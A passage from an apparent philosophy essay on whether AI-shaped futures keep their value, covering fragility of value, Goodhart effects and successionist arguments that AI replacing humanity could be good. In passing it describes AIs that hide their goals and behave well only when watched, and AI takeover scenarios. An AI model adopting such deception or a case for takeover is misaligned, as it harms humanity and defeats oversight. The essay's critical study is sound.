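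The consciousness case is more convincing than the novelty case, because a hedonist might be delighted with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss. Even people who dislike the idea may think that the experience is wonderful once and that the repetitions add nothing. On that view, the future would contain one wonderful experience when it could have contained trillions of different ones, so it would have "almost nothing of worth" only compared with what was possible.

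Yudkowsky isn't objecting to strangeness. He would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks that only minds that value variety, experience and discovery would work to create such a civilisation, and that most other goals lead to something more like paperclips. (Whether alien values could still produce something worthwhile is a further dispute.)

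### Ten goods and four ways to combine them

Whether losing one good ruins the future depends on how the goods combine to determine its value. Suppose there are ten equally important goods, including consciousness, and each can range from 0 to 100 per cent of its best level. The table shows the share of the best possible value that remains after three kinds of error.

| How the goods combine | One good other than consciousness is missing | Consciousness is missing | Every good reaches 90% |
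|---|---|---|---|
| Add them up | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Multiply them together | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| The lowest one sets the total | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Average the other nine, then multiply by consciousness | 89% | 0 | 81% |

If the value of the future is the sum of ten equally important goods, an AI that completely ignored one of them would still produce a future 90 per cent as good as the best. If the goods multiply, ignoring one leaves a future with no value. Many small errors are then serious too, because achieving 90 per cent of each good would produce a future only about 35 per cent as good as the best.

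In Yudkowsky's cases, something is completely missing. If we agree that a world without consciousness is worthless, we have to reject the additive view. But the other three rows are all compatible with this judgement, and they give very different results for small errors. The last row fits what most people think about individual lives. Someone who never cared for music or painting may have had a very good life, but nothing could make up for never having been conscious. The last row also fits Yudkowsky's qualification that only some single losses would destroy all value.

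He has sometimes made a stronger claim. Carlsmith's essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* quotes him as writing that if you begin to change an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value that an AI creates by following it "falls off rapidly". The cases of missing novelty and missing consciousness don't show that value falls this quickly.

### Is a near miss good enough?

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace also doubted that any error in our description of a good future would lose everything, because the usual examples leave out some value entirely. People make that kind of mistake when they write a list by hand, but a system that learns from examples tends to make different ones. Grace has compared values to faces. Faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs usually include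 noses.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied that he would be impressed once the most face-like image a system could find looked human. Image generators are built to produce typical faces, not the most face-like image possible. When engineers search for whatever image most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and meaningless patterns. The network recognises ordinary pictures well, but some very strange possible images score even higher.

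Under Goodhart's law, a measure often stops being a good guide once people aim at it. In an ordinary town, the number of people in the parks may be a fair sign of how pleasant life is. But a machine with unlimited power to fill the parks could do so by locking people in, and the number would no longer show how pleasant life is. Carlsmith describes the general version of this problem, known as extremal Goodhart. Two goals can agree across the cases people normally meet but diverge when a powerful mind searches a much larger range of possibilities for the most extreme one. The future that scores highest on the slightly wrong goal might then be no better, by the right standard, than one picked at random.

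Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, and a small calculation shows where it can fail. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, and an AI's estimate of any future's worth is off by at most 5 points. The AI will rate the best future at 95 or higher. It will choose a different one only if it rates that one at least as highly, so the future it chooses must be worth at least 90, however powerful the AI is. Small errors everywhere are therefore safe. The danger comes from an AI that is right about nearly everything but badly wrong about a few unfamiliar possibilities, because a powerful search might find them.

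One reviewer of Grace's post objected that people debating whether value is fragile were often arguing about different things. The reviewer defined fragility as how sensitive the outcome is to a small change in someone's motives, which depends on what happens between the motives and the outcome. Suppose an AI's goals leave out variety. If it takes over the world at once and pursues those goals as hard as it can, people might repeat one pleasant experience forever. If it pursues them only mildly, or people can still correct it, the same flaw may do little harm. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that a future will be nearly worthless if nothing steers it towards what we value, even if a slightly flawed AI wouldn't produce such a future.

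Grace thinks that if AI becomes influential gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its goals faster than it gains power. She suggests that even if some errors became permanent, we might still recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one imaginable. Her optimism is weaker if an AI hides its goals, because people can't correct an error they haven't noticed. The AI's goals might also be far from what its makers intended, because the training meant to correct them would only have taught it to behave well while someone was watching.

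### Knowing what people value and wanting it

The success of language models has reopened this dispute. In Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wants to save their mother from a burning building and wishes for her to be further from its centre. The wish comes true when she is thrown out. It left out many other things the wisher cared about, including that she be alive and unhurt.

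Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that GPT-4 usually follows the intention behind an instruction and not just the literal words. He also thinks it can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, at least when they are described in text. A program could therefore use a model like GPT-4 to rate how good each possible outcome would be. Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be much harder to write down what people value in a form that a machine can use. He thinks they should be more optimistic now that this part of the problem looks easier, although he doesn't claim that GPT-4 itself cares about what is good.

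Yudkowsky replied that he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thinks the difficulty is getting the right values into its preferences. Complexity matters because the more detail a goal contains, the less likely training is to produce exactly that goal by luck. In a note he later added to the essay about wishes, he explains that the essay is about what people need an AI to want, not what it can understand.

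A defender of Barnett could answer that the necessary instruction is now very short: "ask the language model what is good, then do that." One critic commented on Barnett's post that "phone a random person and ask what is good" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Others replied that a person on the phone would be too slow and wouldn't understand the superintelligence's plans, whereas engineers could build a language model into the system and have it assess every decision. That is an advantage, but a superintelligence that aimed only for high ratings from the model would have a reason to look for outcomes that the model overrated. The calculation about small errors applies here too. Average human judgement may be reliable about burning buildings but badly wrong about some kinds of digital mind.

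People also disagree about whether current models have values of their own. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* accepts that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it. Barnett finds it more plausible that the model's good behaviour will carry over to new situations, as a person's usually would, but he accepts that smarter systems might be harder to align. Those who think that models only predict morality need evidence too, since there is no agreed test for whether a machine cares about something. A machine's behaviour is some evidence, though the rule-breaking agents of 2026 count against Barnett's view.

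### Are other people's values a threat too?

Yudkowsky finds a future of endlessly repeated bliss worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with one. Some would also accept life in an experience machine, which gives people wonderful experiences of things that aren't really happening. Carlsmith reasons that if these friends still held their views after careful reflection, and small differences in values would ruin the future, as Yudkowsky suggests, then the friends would be as dangerous to everything Yudkowsky cares about as a paperclip maximiser.

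People with different moral views agree about most everyday cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares these views to train lines that share a stretch of track and then split. If they pursued their views as far as possible, a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious believer might have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant jewelled cubes. Classical utilitarians often read the same books and argue in the same way as negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer an empty one. Even two classical utilitarians who disagreed slightly about which experience is most pleasant would each regard the other's ideal universe as a waste.

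MIRI's explanation of why AIs go wrong also seems to apply to people. Soares expects the first advanced AIs to be tangles of conflicting impulses, whose final goals will depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects its goals. Carlsmith points out that human minds are tangled too, and that nothing corrects our goals this way either. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so they would disagree about who should benefit even if they agreed about what a good life is.

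The same reasoning can make people distrust their own future selves. Reading a book or falling in love changes what someone cares about, at least slightly. If every small change in values would make the future lose most of its worth, the only person you could trust to rule the universe is yourself as you are now, and you should take control before your values change. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks Yudkowsky's assumptions lead toward this conclusion unless something else rules it out.

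Even if small differences in values could ruin the future, other people might be less of a threat, because people might come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended properly. Alternatively, small differences may not ruin the future. Carlsmith expects that many people, if they had complete power, would create futures far better than one full of paperclips. Anyone who agrees has to explain why an AI that had learned its values from people would do so much worse. Its values might be much further from ours than any person's are, but then the argument depends on a large difference in values.

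How much is lost also depends on the values used to judge the outcome. Suppose an AI mostly wants paperclips but cares slightly about people getting what they want. It might leave us the Milky Way and use the rest of the universe for paperclips, a compromise like the one Bostrom suggested for hedonium. Most people would be satisfied with this, but on the total view it would be almost a complete loss. A negative utilitarian might prefer a universe of paperclips to one full of people, because it would contain no suffering.

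### Could a wonderful future be mostly a failure?

Carlsmith's argument concerns other people's ideals taken to extremes. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider a future that almost everyone would like, which they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives on earth or in space, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this future might still have only a small fraction of the value it could have had.

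"No Easy Eutopia" measures the value of a future by which gambles would be worth taking. Extinction with no worthwhile successors counts as 0, and the best feasible future, roughly the best one in ten thousand, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two outcomes. A future is "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is worth at least 0.9.

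Common-sense utopia could fall short in ways that nobody living there would notice:

- It might be too small. The part of the universe that people could affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, so on the total view, filling only the Milky Way with good lives would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.
- People might own digital minds that enjoy their work but could have had far better lives. If digital minds had full voting rights instead, they would soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.
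- People might be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, a world of friendship and achievement wastes resources that could have produced more pleasure. If friendship and achievement matter too, a world of blissful machines wastes them.
- A society might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

History gives some support to this worry. People in slave-owning societies often didn't see that slavery was wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe we are living through a moral catastrophe, because factory farming makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year. People with other moral views would point to abortion, extreme inequality or the loss of religious faith. They disagree about what has gone wrong, but many of them think the world has lost much of its possible value.

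Moorhouse and MacAskill show how such flaws compound by applying the multiplicative view to randomly chosen levels. If five independent factors can each take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability, each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. The best one in ten thousand of these futures score about 0.64 or higher, so a mostly great future must score at least half that, or 0.32. Only about six in a thousand do.

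These results depend heavily on how low each factor can fall. If each factor were equally likely to take any value from 0.8 to 1, the average product would be about 0.59. The results also depend on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be better at working out what makes lives go well, so high values on different factors might occur together. The model shows how a future with only a few flaws could lose most of its value, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

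### How fussy should we be?

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", for different reasons. A view is fussy if very few futures would be mostly great by its standards, and "easygoing" if many different futures would be. Someone who cares only that people are free, safe and able to live as they choose would consider common-sense utopia close to perfect, and might object that Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking too much.

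On some views, including the total view, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. A mostly great future would then have to use most of the reachable universe in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses are probably far better than almost all others, just as a few experiences seem far better than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect he was exaggerating, but other kinds of mind might be capable of experiences much better than any human has had.

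Someone can avoid this by holding that value has an upper limit. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to come near it, and value still grows almost in proportion to what we do. To be easygoing, one has to set a limit on the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on how goods and bads combine:

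- If they have separate limits, small amounts of suffering become very important. Suppose that one star system full of good lives reaches half the upper limit, and one full of terrible lives reaches half the lower limit. A civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy with good lives would then fail to be mostly great if the bad lives in it, all together, would fill one star system.
- If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, the view is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. Imagine a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced by a million galaxies of happiness. This is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great.

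Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that an easygoing view is probably wrong. They admit that this conclusion is hard to believe, because it implies that a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. A critic can treat this as a reason to reject the fussy views. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that the easygoing views have problems at least as serious, but people may be more confident that the gamble is a bad one than they are about how value adds up across galaxies. Even someone who accepts the ranking needn't take the gamble. A moral theory can rank one prospect above another and still forbid people to choose it, for example because choosing it would risk killing everyone without their consent.

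Someone who is unsure which view of value is right will also find it hard to decide how much risk to take for a better future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and the rest split equally between eutopia and extinction, with an ambitious one, which has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and eutopia 1. If value grows in proportion to resources, and the worst future is as bad as the best is good, the cautious option is worth about 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6. If value has limits in both directions and common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the figures are 0.77 and 0.6. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, a 10 per cent chance of dystopia could outweigh everything else. Combining these results requires deciding how a unit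 of value on one view compares with a unit on another, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find that different reasonable ways of doing this lead to different choices.

They also point out that even if few possible futures are good, people can reach one if they aim well. Society might come to agree on the right values, or people with different values might trade. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible could take distant galaxies, while someone who wants wilderness and traditional human life could keep the earth, and both would get most of what they want. Yudkowsky's view also allows for a good future if someone deliberately steers towards it.

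A very fussy view of value reduces how much an AI takeover would destroy. If a future under human control would probably achieve only 3 per cent of what was possible, an AI that replaced it with paperclips would destroy that 3 per cent, not the whole 100. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that improving the futures in which people survive can do more good than making survival more likely. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and would then achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value, for an expected total of 8 per cent. Removing the risk completely would raise the total to 10 per cent, while improving those futures from 10 to 30 per cent would raise it to 24. On these numbers, someone who cared only about the value of the long-term future would do more good by improving it than by preventing an AI takeover, but someone who also cared about the eight billion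 people whom a takeover might kill could reasonably put preventing it first.

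## Could a future in which AI replaces humans be good?

If even a wonderful human future would probably fall far short of the best possible one, perhaps other minds could do better. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Few people hold this view, but some of them helped build modern AI, including Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Sutton imagines that AIs take over and kill everyone, then asks, "is it so bad?" He thinks it is arrogant to assume that our form of life should last forever.

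Most philosophers who defend replacement want a much milder version, in which people choose to be replaced, nobody uses force, and the successors are AIs designed to live well or behave well. Sutton's question covers any AI that wins, including one that nobody would have chosen. Other writers want humans and AIs to share the future, which isn't replacement. An argument for one of these positions often doesn't support the others.

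### The children of our minds

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that a person is a pattern, made an early case for replacement in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage quoted by Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he wrote that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by creating AIs that will take over from us. He welcomed these machines as "the children of our minds" and compared humanity to elderly parents who fade away while their children seek their own fortunes.

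Comparing AIs to humanity's children doesn't show that it would be good for them to replace us. The comparison makes replacement sound natural because parents often hope that their children will outlive and outdo them. But parents are usually glad of their children's success because they love them and the children's lives are going well, and calling a machine a child doesn't show that it has a life that can go well. Even if it has one, it would be wrong for it to kill humans for their resources, just as it would be wrong for a child to kill its parents for their house.

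Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, gives a moral reason for replacement. He says people become more moral by learning that others have hopes, fears and pains like their own, and that these matter too. He calls this the "Copernican turn" because it involves realising that one isn't the centre of the universe. He thinks we are morally required to get better at this, as we are not with mathematics. But he also thinks evolution has limited how moral we can become, because it left us with strong preferences for our relatives, our own group and mating. For example, he says that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed, and compares this with male langur monkeys killing infants fathered by a rival. Machines could have our intelligence and sympathy without this evolutionary history. He concludes that we should build them and then bring about our own extinction,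 since we would be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental".

Dietrich's evidence shows that people have dangerous tendencies, but it gives little indication of how well laws and customs can restrain them. The great majority of stepfathers don't abuse children. Human nature can't have changed much in the past 150 years. Yet as Dietrich mentions, whole societies accepted slavery back then, and every country has now made it illegal, although many people still practise it.

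Dietrich's last step is also hard to follow. If the machines had completed the Copernican turn, our hopes and fears would matter to them, and they would presumably want us to flourish. Dietrich would have to show that people do so much harm to each other and to animals that only extinction could stop it, but highly intelligent and moral machines could surely find a gentler solution.

### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

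In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gave a more careful argument, which depends on how well our successors would live:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, emotion and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
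3. When a fairly small sacrifice by us would make the lives of future generations much better, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if artificial creatures had them instead of humans.
5. Humanity could die out in reasonable comfort, so the cost to us would be low.
6. So once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and leave our resources to them.

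Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have artificial descendants for company. He claims only that it would be "good and decent" for us to replace ourselves. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do so, and thinks people may have a right to go on having natural children.

Shiller assumes the first two premises. The second looks less safe than it did in 2017, because vices can come from training as well as from evolution. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of vices, and Betley's experiment showed that a little training in one kind of bad behaviour can produce others.

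The third premise is the main moral claim in the argument. Shiller derives it from the less controversial principle that we shouldn't make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves. Continuing to heat the planet for profit seems wrong, for example. Because of the non-identity problem, the reason can't be that it harms particular future people, so it must be that it leads to worse lives than there could have been. Shiller argues that if this is a reason to reject a policy, the prospect of better lives is equally a reason to adopt one. He adds that almost every policy has some bad effects in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if future benefits didn't count too.

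A critic could answer the second point by saying that future benefits can offset future harms but aren't in themselves a reason to act. That doesn't answer the first point. Somebody will live in the future either way, and Shiller thinks it should be whoever would live best, which is different from asking us to fill an empty world with happy beings.

But the same reasoning can be applied to people. Suppose one country's people are reliably happier than another's and need less land. If the less happy country stopped having children, its territory could eventually support more of the happier people. Hardly anyone thinks it would be decent of the less happy country to die out. Shiller could reply that the gain would be much smaller than the gain from a utopia, or that any such policy would soon become cruel, but most people would reject the idea even if the gain were large and nobody used force.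 Their resistance can't be a bias in favour of humans, because everyone in the example is human.

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, compares Silicon Valley's hopes for a radically transformed species with twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters favoured certain groups within the existing species. Shiller does build on Julian Savulescu's principle of "procreative beneficence", under which parents should select, of the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. Shiller can answer the complaint about coercion, because eugenicists sterilised people by force and he rules that out. But he still ranks kinds of lives and concludes that the human line should end.

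The fifth premise is doubtful for a simpler reason. Many people badly want grandchildren, or want their language and traditions to continue, so extinction might do significant harm to the people who had to live through it. Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias like favouring one's own race, but even if he is right, losing something you are attached to still harms you. He could answer that this harm would fall on a few generations, while the benefits would continue for as long as the utopia lasted.

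Shiller also considers three objections:

- Human imperfections might make our lives deeper. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever limits would be good for them, and that we can hardly have been lucky enough to get exactly the right amount of misery.
- We could perfect human beings instead. He thinks it would be easier to start again than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfect humans would need a great deal of food and space.
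- Humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that we could keep a "token number" of people in small communities.

The last reply undermines Shiller's conclusion. Ten million people would be about 0.125 per cent of the present population. If they used that share of the resources people use now, the artificial creatures could have the rest. His argument therefore supports a much smaller human population far better than it supports extinction.

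### Offspring that give our own lives meaning

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues from the interests of people alive today. He starts with a thought experiment from Samuel Scheffler, in which you will live a long and normal life but know that a catastrophe will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects this knowledge to make many of your projects lose their value, even though the catastrophe will neither shorten your life nor cause you pain. If so, our lives are meaningful partly because of a "collective afterlife", the lives of those who continue after we die.

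Danaher thinks those who live on after us could be robots with interests and values like ours but without our vulnerability to disease. They would be more likely than biological children to survive, so creating them would make it more likely that our lives have the meaning a collective afterlife provides. Danaher acknowledges that his argument is unlikely to persuade readers who don't share Scheffler's reaction to the doomsday case, and that other moral obligations might outweigh this reason to create the robots.

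The argument supports creating artificial offspring much better than it supports replacing people. Suppose biological humanity has an 80 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years, artificial offspring have a 90 per cent chance, and the two chances are independent. With both, the chance that somebody carries on is 98 per cent. Giving up the humans would lower it to 90. (If the artificial offspring might themselves kill us, the chances aren't independent, and creating them could make things worse.)

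The two qualities Danaher wants are also in tension, because the more robust our successors are, the less they may care about the things we worked for. In one of his examples, someone spends their life looking for a cure for cancer, and their work would lose some of its meaning if nobody were left to need the cure. Robots that never got ill wouldn't need it either.

### The "worthy successor" and its supporters

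Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has turned successionism into a small movement. He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. This definition comes from WIRED's report, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, on a symposium Faggella held in San Francisco in 2025. About a hundred people attended, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025).

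Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a second, invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella told the audience that the flame of consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch now carrying it. If AI could carry it much further and produce kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy.

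The attendees didn't all want the same thing. A biologist hoped humans would merge with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher at a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on. A library preserves human writing too, but hardly anyone would say humanity had survived if no one were left to read it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella answered that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

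Vox calls the view highly influential, citing prominent people who have expressed sympathy with it or with related ideas. Larry Page, a founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for objecting to digital minds taking over. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement called effective accelerationism in 2022, says that it has no particular allegiance to biological life, and the investor Marc Andreessen has named its thinkers among his "patron saints". A *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, reported in Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, calls such people the "cheerful apocalyptics". None of this shows how many people in the industry agree, and people can attend a symposium without agreeing with it, as Carson did.

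Public remarks on the subject can be hard to interpret. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement, although Musk's words leave open whether people would still be around. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had used the same image in 2017. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him as saying that we could be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it, which was the option he preferred.

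Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the word "successionism" hides a more widespread view. Many people in the industry reject replacement by separate machines but want transformed versions of themselves to replace our species. Torres counts this view as pro-extinctionist too. Whether that is right depends partly on what "humanity" includes, and a person who survives as an upload has at least not been replaced by someone else.

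Someone can be resigned to AI rule without approving of it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a person at a big AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He doesn't prefer that outcome, but he thinks nobody can now prevent superintelligence, and he is more afraid that everyone will die.

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests why successionist ideas spread among people who build AI. Working on a technology that might end humanity causes psychological strain, and people can relieve it by adopting a theory on which they are heroes and the future will be good. This may well explain part of the theory's appeal, but it doesn't show that the theory is false, and people who want to go on living also have a motive for rejecting it.

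### Would anybody be there?

Faggella's torch is no use if the flame goes out, because the result would be Bostrom's uninhabited society.

Shiller argues that artificial minds could be conscious. Engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do. If neurons control everything we do, then artificial neurons in the right arrangement should produce a creature that acts just as we do. People could still debate whether it felt anything, but Shiller thinks there would be considerable pressure to say that it did. The argument is most persuasive for a close copy of a brain. Today's language models aren't built that way, and they learned to write about feelings from people who have them, so what they write about their own feelings is weak evidence that they have any.

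Conscious AIs wouldn't be enough to make such a future good either, because conscious beings can be miserable. Evolution gave animals pain because it helped them survive, and training might give AIs something similar because it helps them perform. A company has reason to build a system that works hard, whether or not the system enjoys its life. Shiller avoids this problem by assuming that designers could choose what their creations feel. Someone who expects the most competitive AI to take over can't assume that.

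Suppose we can't tell whether AIs are conscious, and that an average human life is worth 60, while an AI's life is worth 100 if it is conscious and nothing if it isn't. Replacing one person with one AI then has a higher expected value only if the chance that the AI is conscious is above 60 per cent. But if AIs were so efficient that a hundred of them could live on the resources one person uses, the chance would only have to be above 0.6 per cent. If it were 1 per cent, someone who maximised expected value would have to replace humanity despite being almost certain that the AIs weren't conscious.

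Most people would take this as another reason to distrust the rule when the probabilities are small. Waiting is also better than gambling. If people kept control and continued to study consciousness, they could still create successors later. But if successors replaced humanity and turned out to feel nothing, nobody could bring humanity back.

Waiting is risky if AIs are already conscious, because people might be mistreating them in the meantime. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard both to keep them from threatening us and to treat them well. This is also a problem for supporters of a worthy successor. To find out whether an AI was worthy, people might have to confine it, deceive it and alter its mind, which would be seriously wrong to do to a person.

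### Are unaligned AIs any worse than we are?

In *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked when an AI that wasn't trying to do what people want would still be morally valuable. He observed that many people think we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thought this view came from comparing AIs to children, when one could just as well compare them to companies. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the universe maximising something like profit might be valuable, but that is far from obvious. He also pointed out that we might owe an AI sympathy and decent treatment without having any reason to give it the universe, though the two questions are easy to confuse.

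Christiano explored a test based on a form of the golden rule. People might raise AIs in a simulated world, where they evolved and built a civilisation much as we did, and hand over control only if those AIs would do the same for beings in our position. An AI that passed would at least be capable of generosity towards strangers. But we would be trusting it because its values resembled our better ones, so the test does not support handing over control to just any AI.

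Matthew Barnett is much more optimistic. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he points out that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nothing behind, whereas AIs that took over might build an advanced civilisation. A utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible in the long run should have no preference between humans and AIs as such. If so, the usual calculation of astronomical stakes is wrong to treat a takeover as if it destroyed almost everything of value.

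Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) asks whether unaligned AIs would produce less well-being than people would. He thinks it is a stereotype to picture them as paperclip maximisers. They might be conscious, perhaps more intensely than we are. Most people aren't utilitarians, so AIs that served human preferences wouldn't be trying to fill the universe with well-being either. He concludes that on the total view it is unclear whether aligning AI with human preferences is good or bad for the long-term future. Alignment is much more clearly good if what matters is preserving the human species or helping people alive now.

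A commenter on Barnett's post objects that most of the value in the future will probably come from deliberate attempts to create it, and very little from ordinary economic activity. Suppose, for example, that people spend 1 per cent of their resources on creating excellent lives, and that this spending creates a thousand times as much value per unit as the rest. That 1 per cent would then create about 91 per cent of all the value. An AI civilisation that was just as rich but made no such effort would be worth about 9 per cent as much as the human one.

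Barnett can reply that AIs might make the effort too, and might be more altruistic than we are. He can also ask whether the same worry applies to our grandchildren, whose values we don't know either. He would give unaligned AIs legal rights and some control of the future, as we do with children who may not share our exact values. The comparison has some merit, but we have much more evidence about how children turn out, and no single generation of them can seize everything at once. Sharing control with AIs also differs from losing it to them, so somebody could accept Barnett's proposal and still oppose a takeover.

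### Caring about other minds and still objecting

Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds that run on transistors and have desires nothing like ours, and they hope humanity will one day build minds that surpass it. But they oppose building superintelligence soon because they expect it to go badly for non-human minds as well as for humans. Such an AI might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They think most possible minds don't care about variety or about other civilisations, and a mind that didn't could take all the resources within reach and prevent anyone else from existing.

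Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an engineer isn't worried about an AI because he expects its values to be complex. The AI then kills everyone, including the children of young alien civilisations, and fills many galaxies with puppets that perform strange dances with nobody watching. The result is complex, since no two of the puppets' utterances are alike.

The charge of speciesism fails here, since Yudkowsky and Soares would object just as strongly if the puppets had replaced a civilisation of happy robots. Their disagreement with Barnett is about what unaligned AIs would do. He expects AIs trained on human culture to think like us in many ways, whereas they expect training to leave an AI with drives that only loosely resemble ours, which it would pursue to extremes once it became powerful. If Barnett were right about this, Yudkowsky and Soares would have less to fear for the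 long-term future, but they would still call killing everyone alive "a grotesque tragedy in its own right".

They also reject the choice between racing ahead and keeping the universe for humans forever. They propose stopping now and later steering towards a future in which people, or their descendants, live alongside new kinds of minds.

### Taking our own side

Other critics would object even to successors who were conscious, happy and kind. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic defence of partiality towards humans in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He argued that our reasons start from our importance to ourselves, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that things will never go well in our part of the universe until they have removed us. A human who agreed and offered to help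 them would invite the question, "Which side are you on?" Nina Panickssery, a present-day critic of successionism, also defends partiality towards humans.

The charge of speciesism applies most directly to this view, and Williams answered it directly. He noted that racists have seldom given "because he's white" as their whole reason. They usually invent claims about intelligence or character, which turn out to be false or irrelevant. But people do give "because she's a human being" as a complete reason for helping a stranger, and hardly anyone finds it shameful.

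This is a good reply to the claim that caring about humans must rest on a mistake, but it doesn't settle how much the preference justifies. You may save your own child from a fire before a stranger's, but you may not kill the stranger's child to get an organ for yours. Similarly, partiality can explain why we needn't follow Shiller's suggestion and give up our future to AIs that don't exist yet, but it is a much weaker excuse for enslaving or destroying conscious AIs that do exist.

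Vox reporter Sigal Samuel takes a position close to Williams's, writing that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us." A successionist could answer that the AIs would be valuable to themselves. If there is no neutral standpoint, neither side can show that the other ought to give way, and an AI with nothing but loyalty to its own kind could use the same words to defend a takeover. This wouldn't have troubled Williams, whose point was that we don't have to win the aliens' agreement before we resist them.

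### What replacement does to the people replaced

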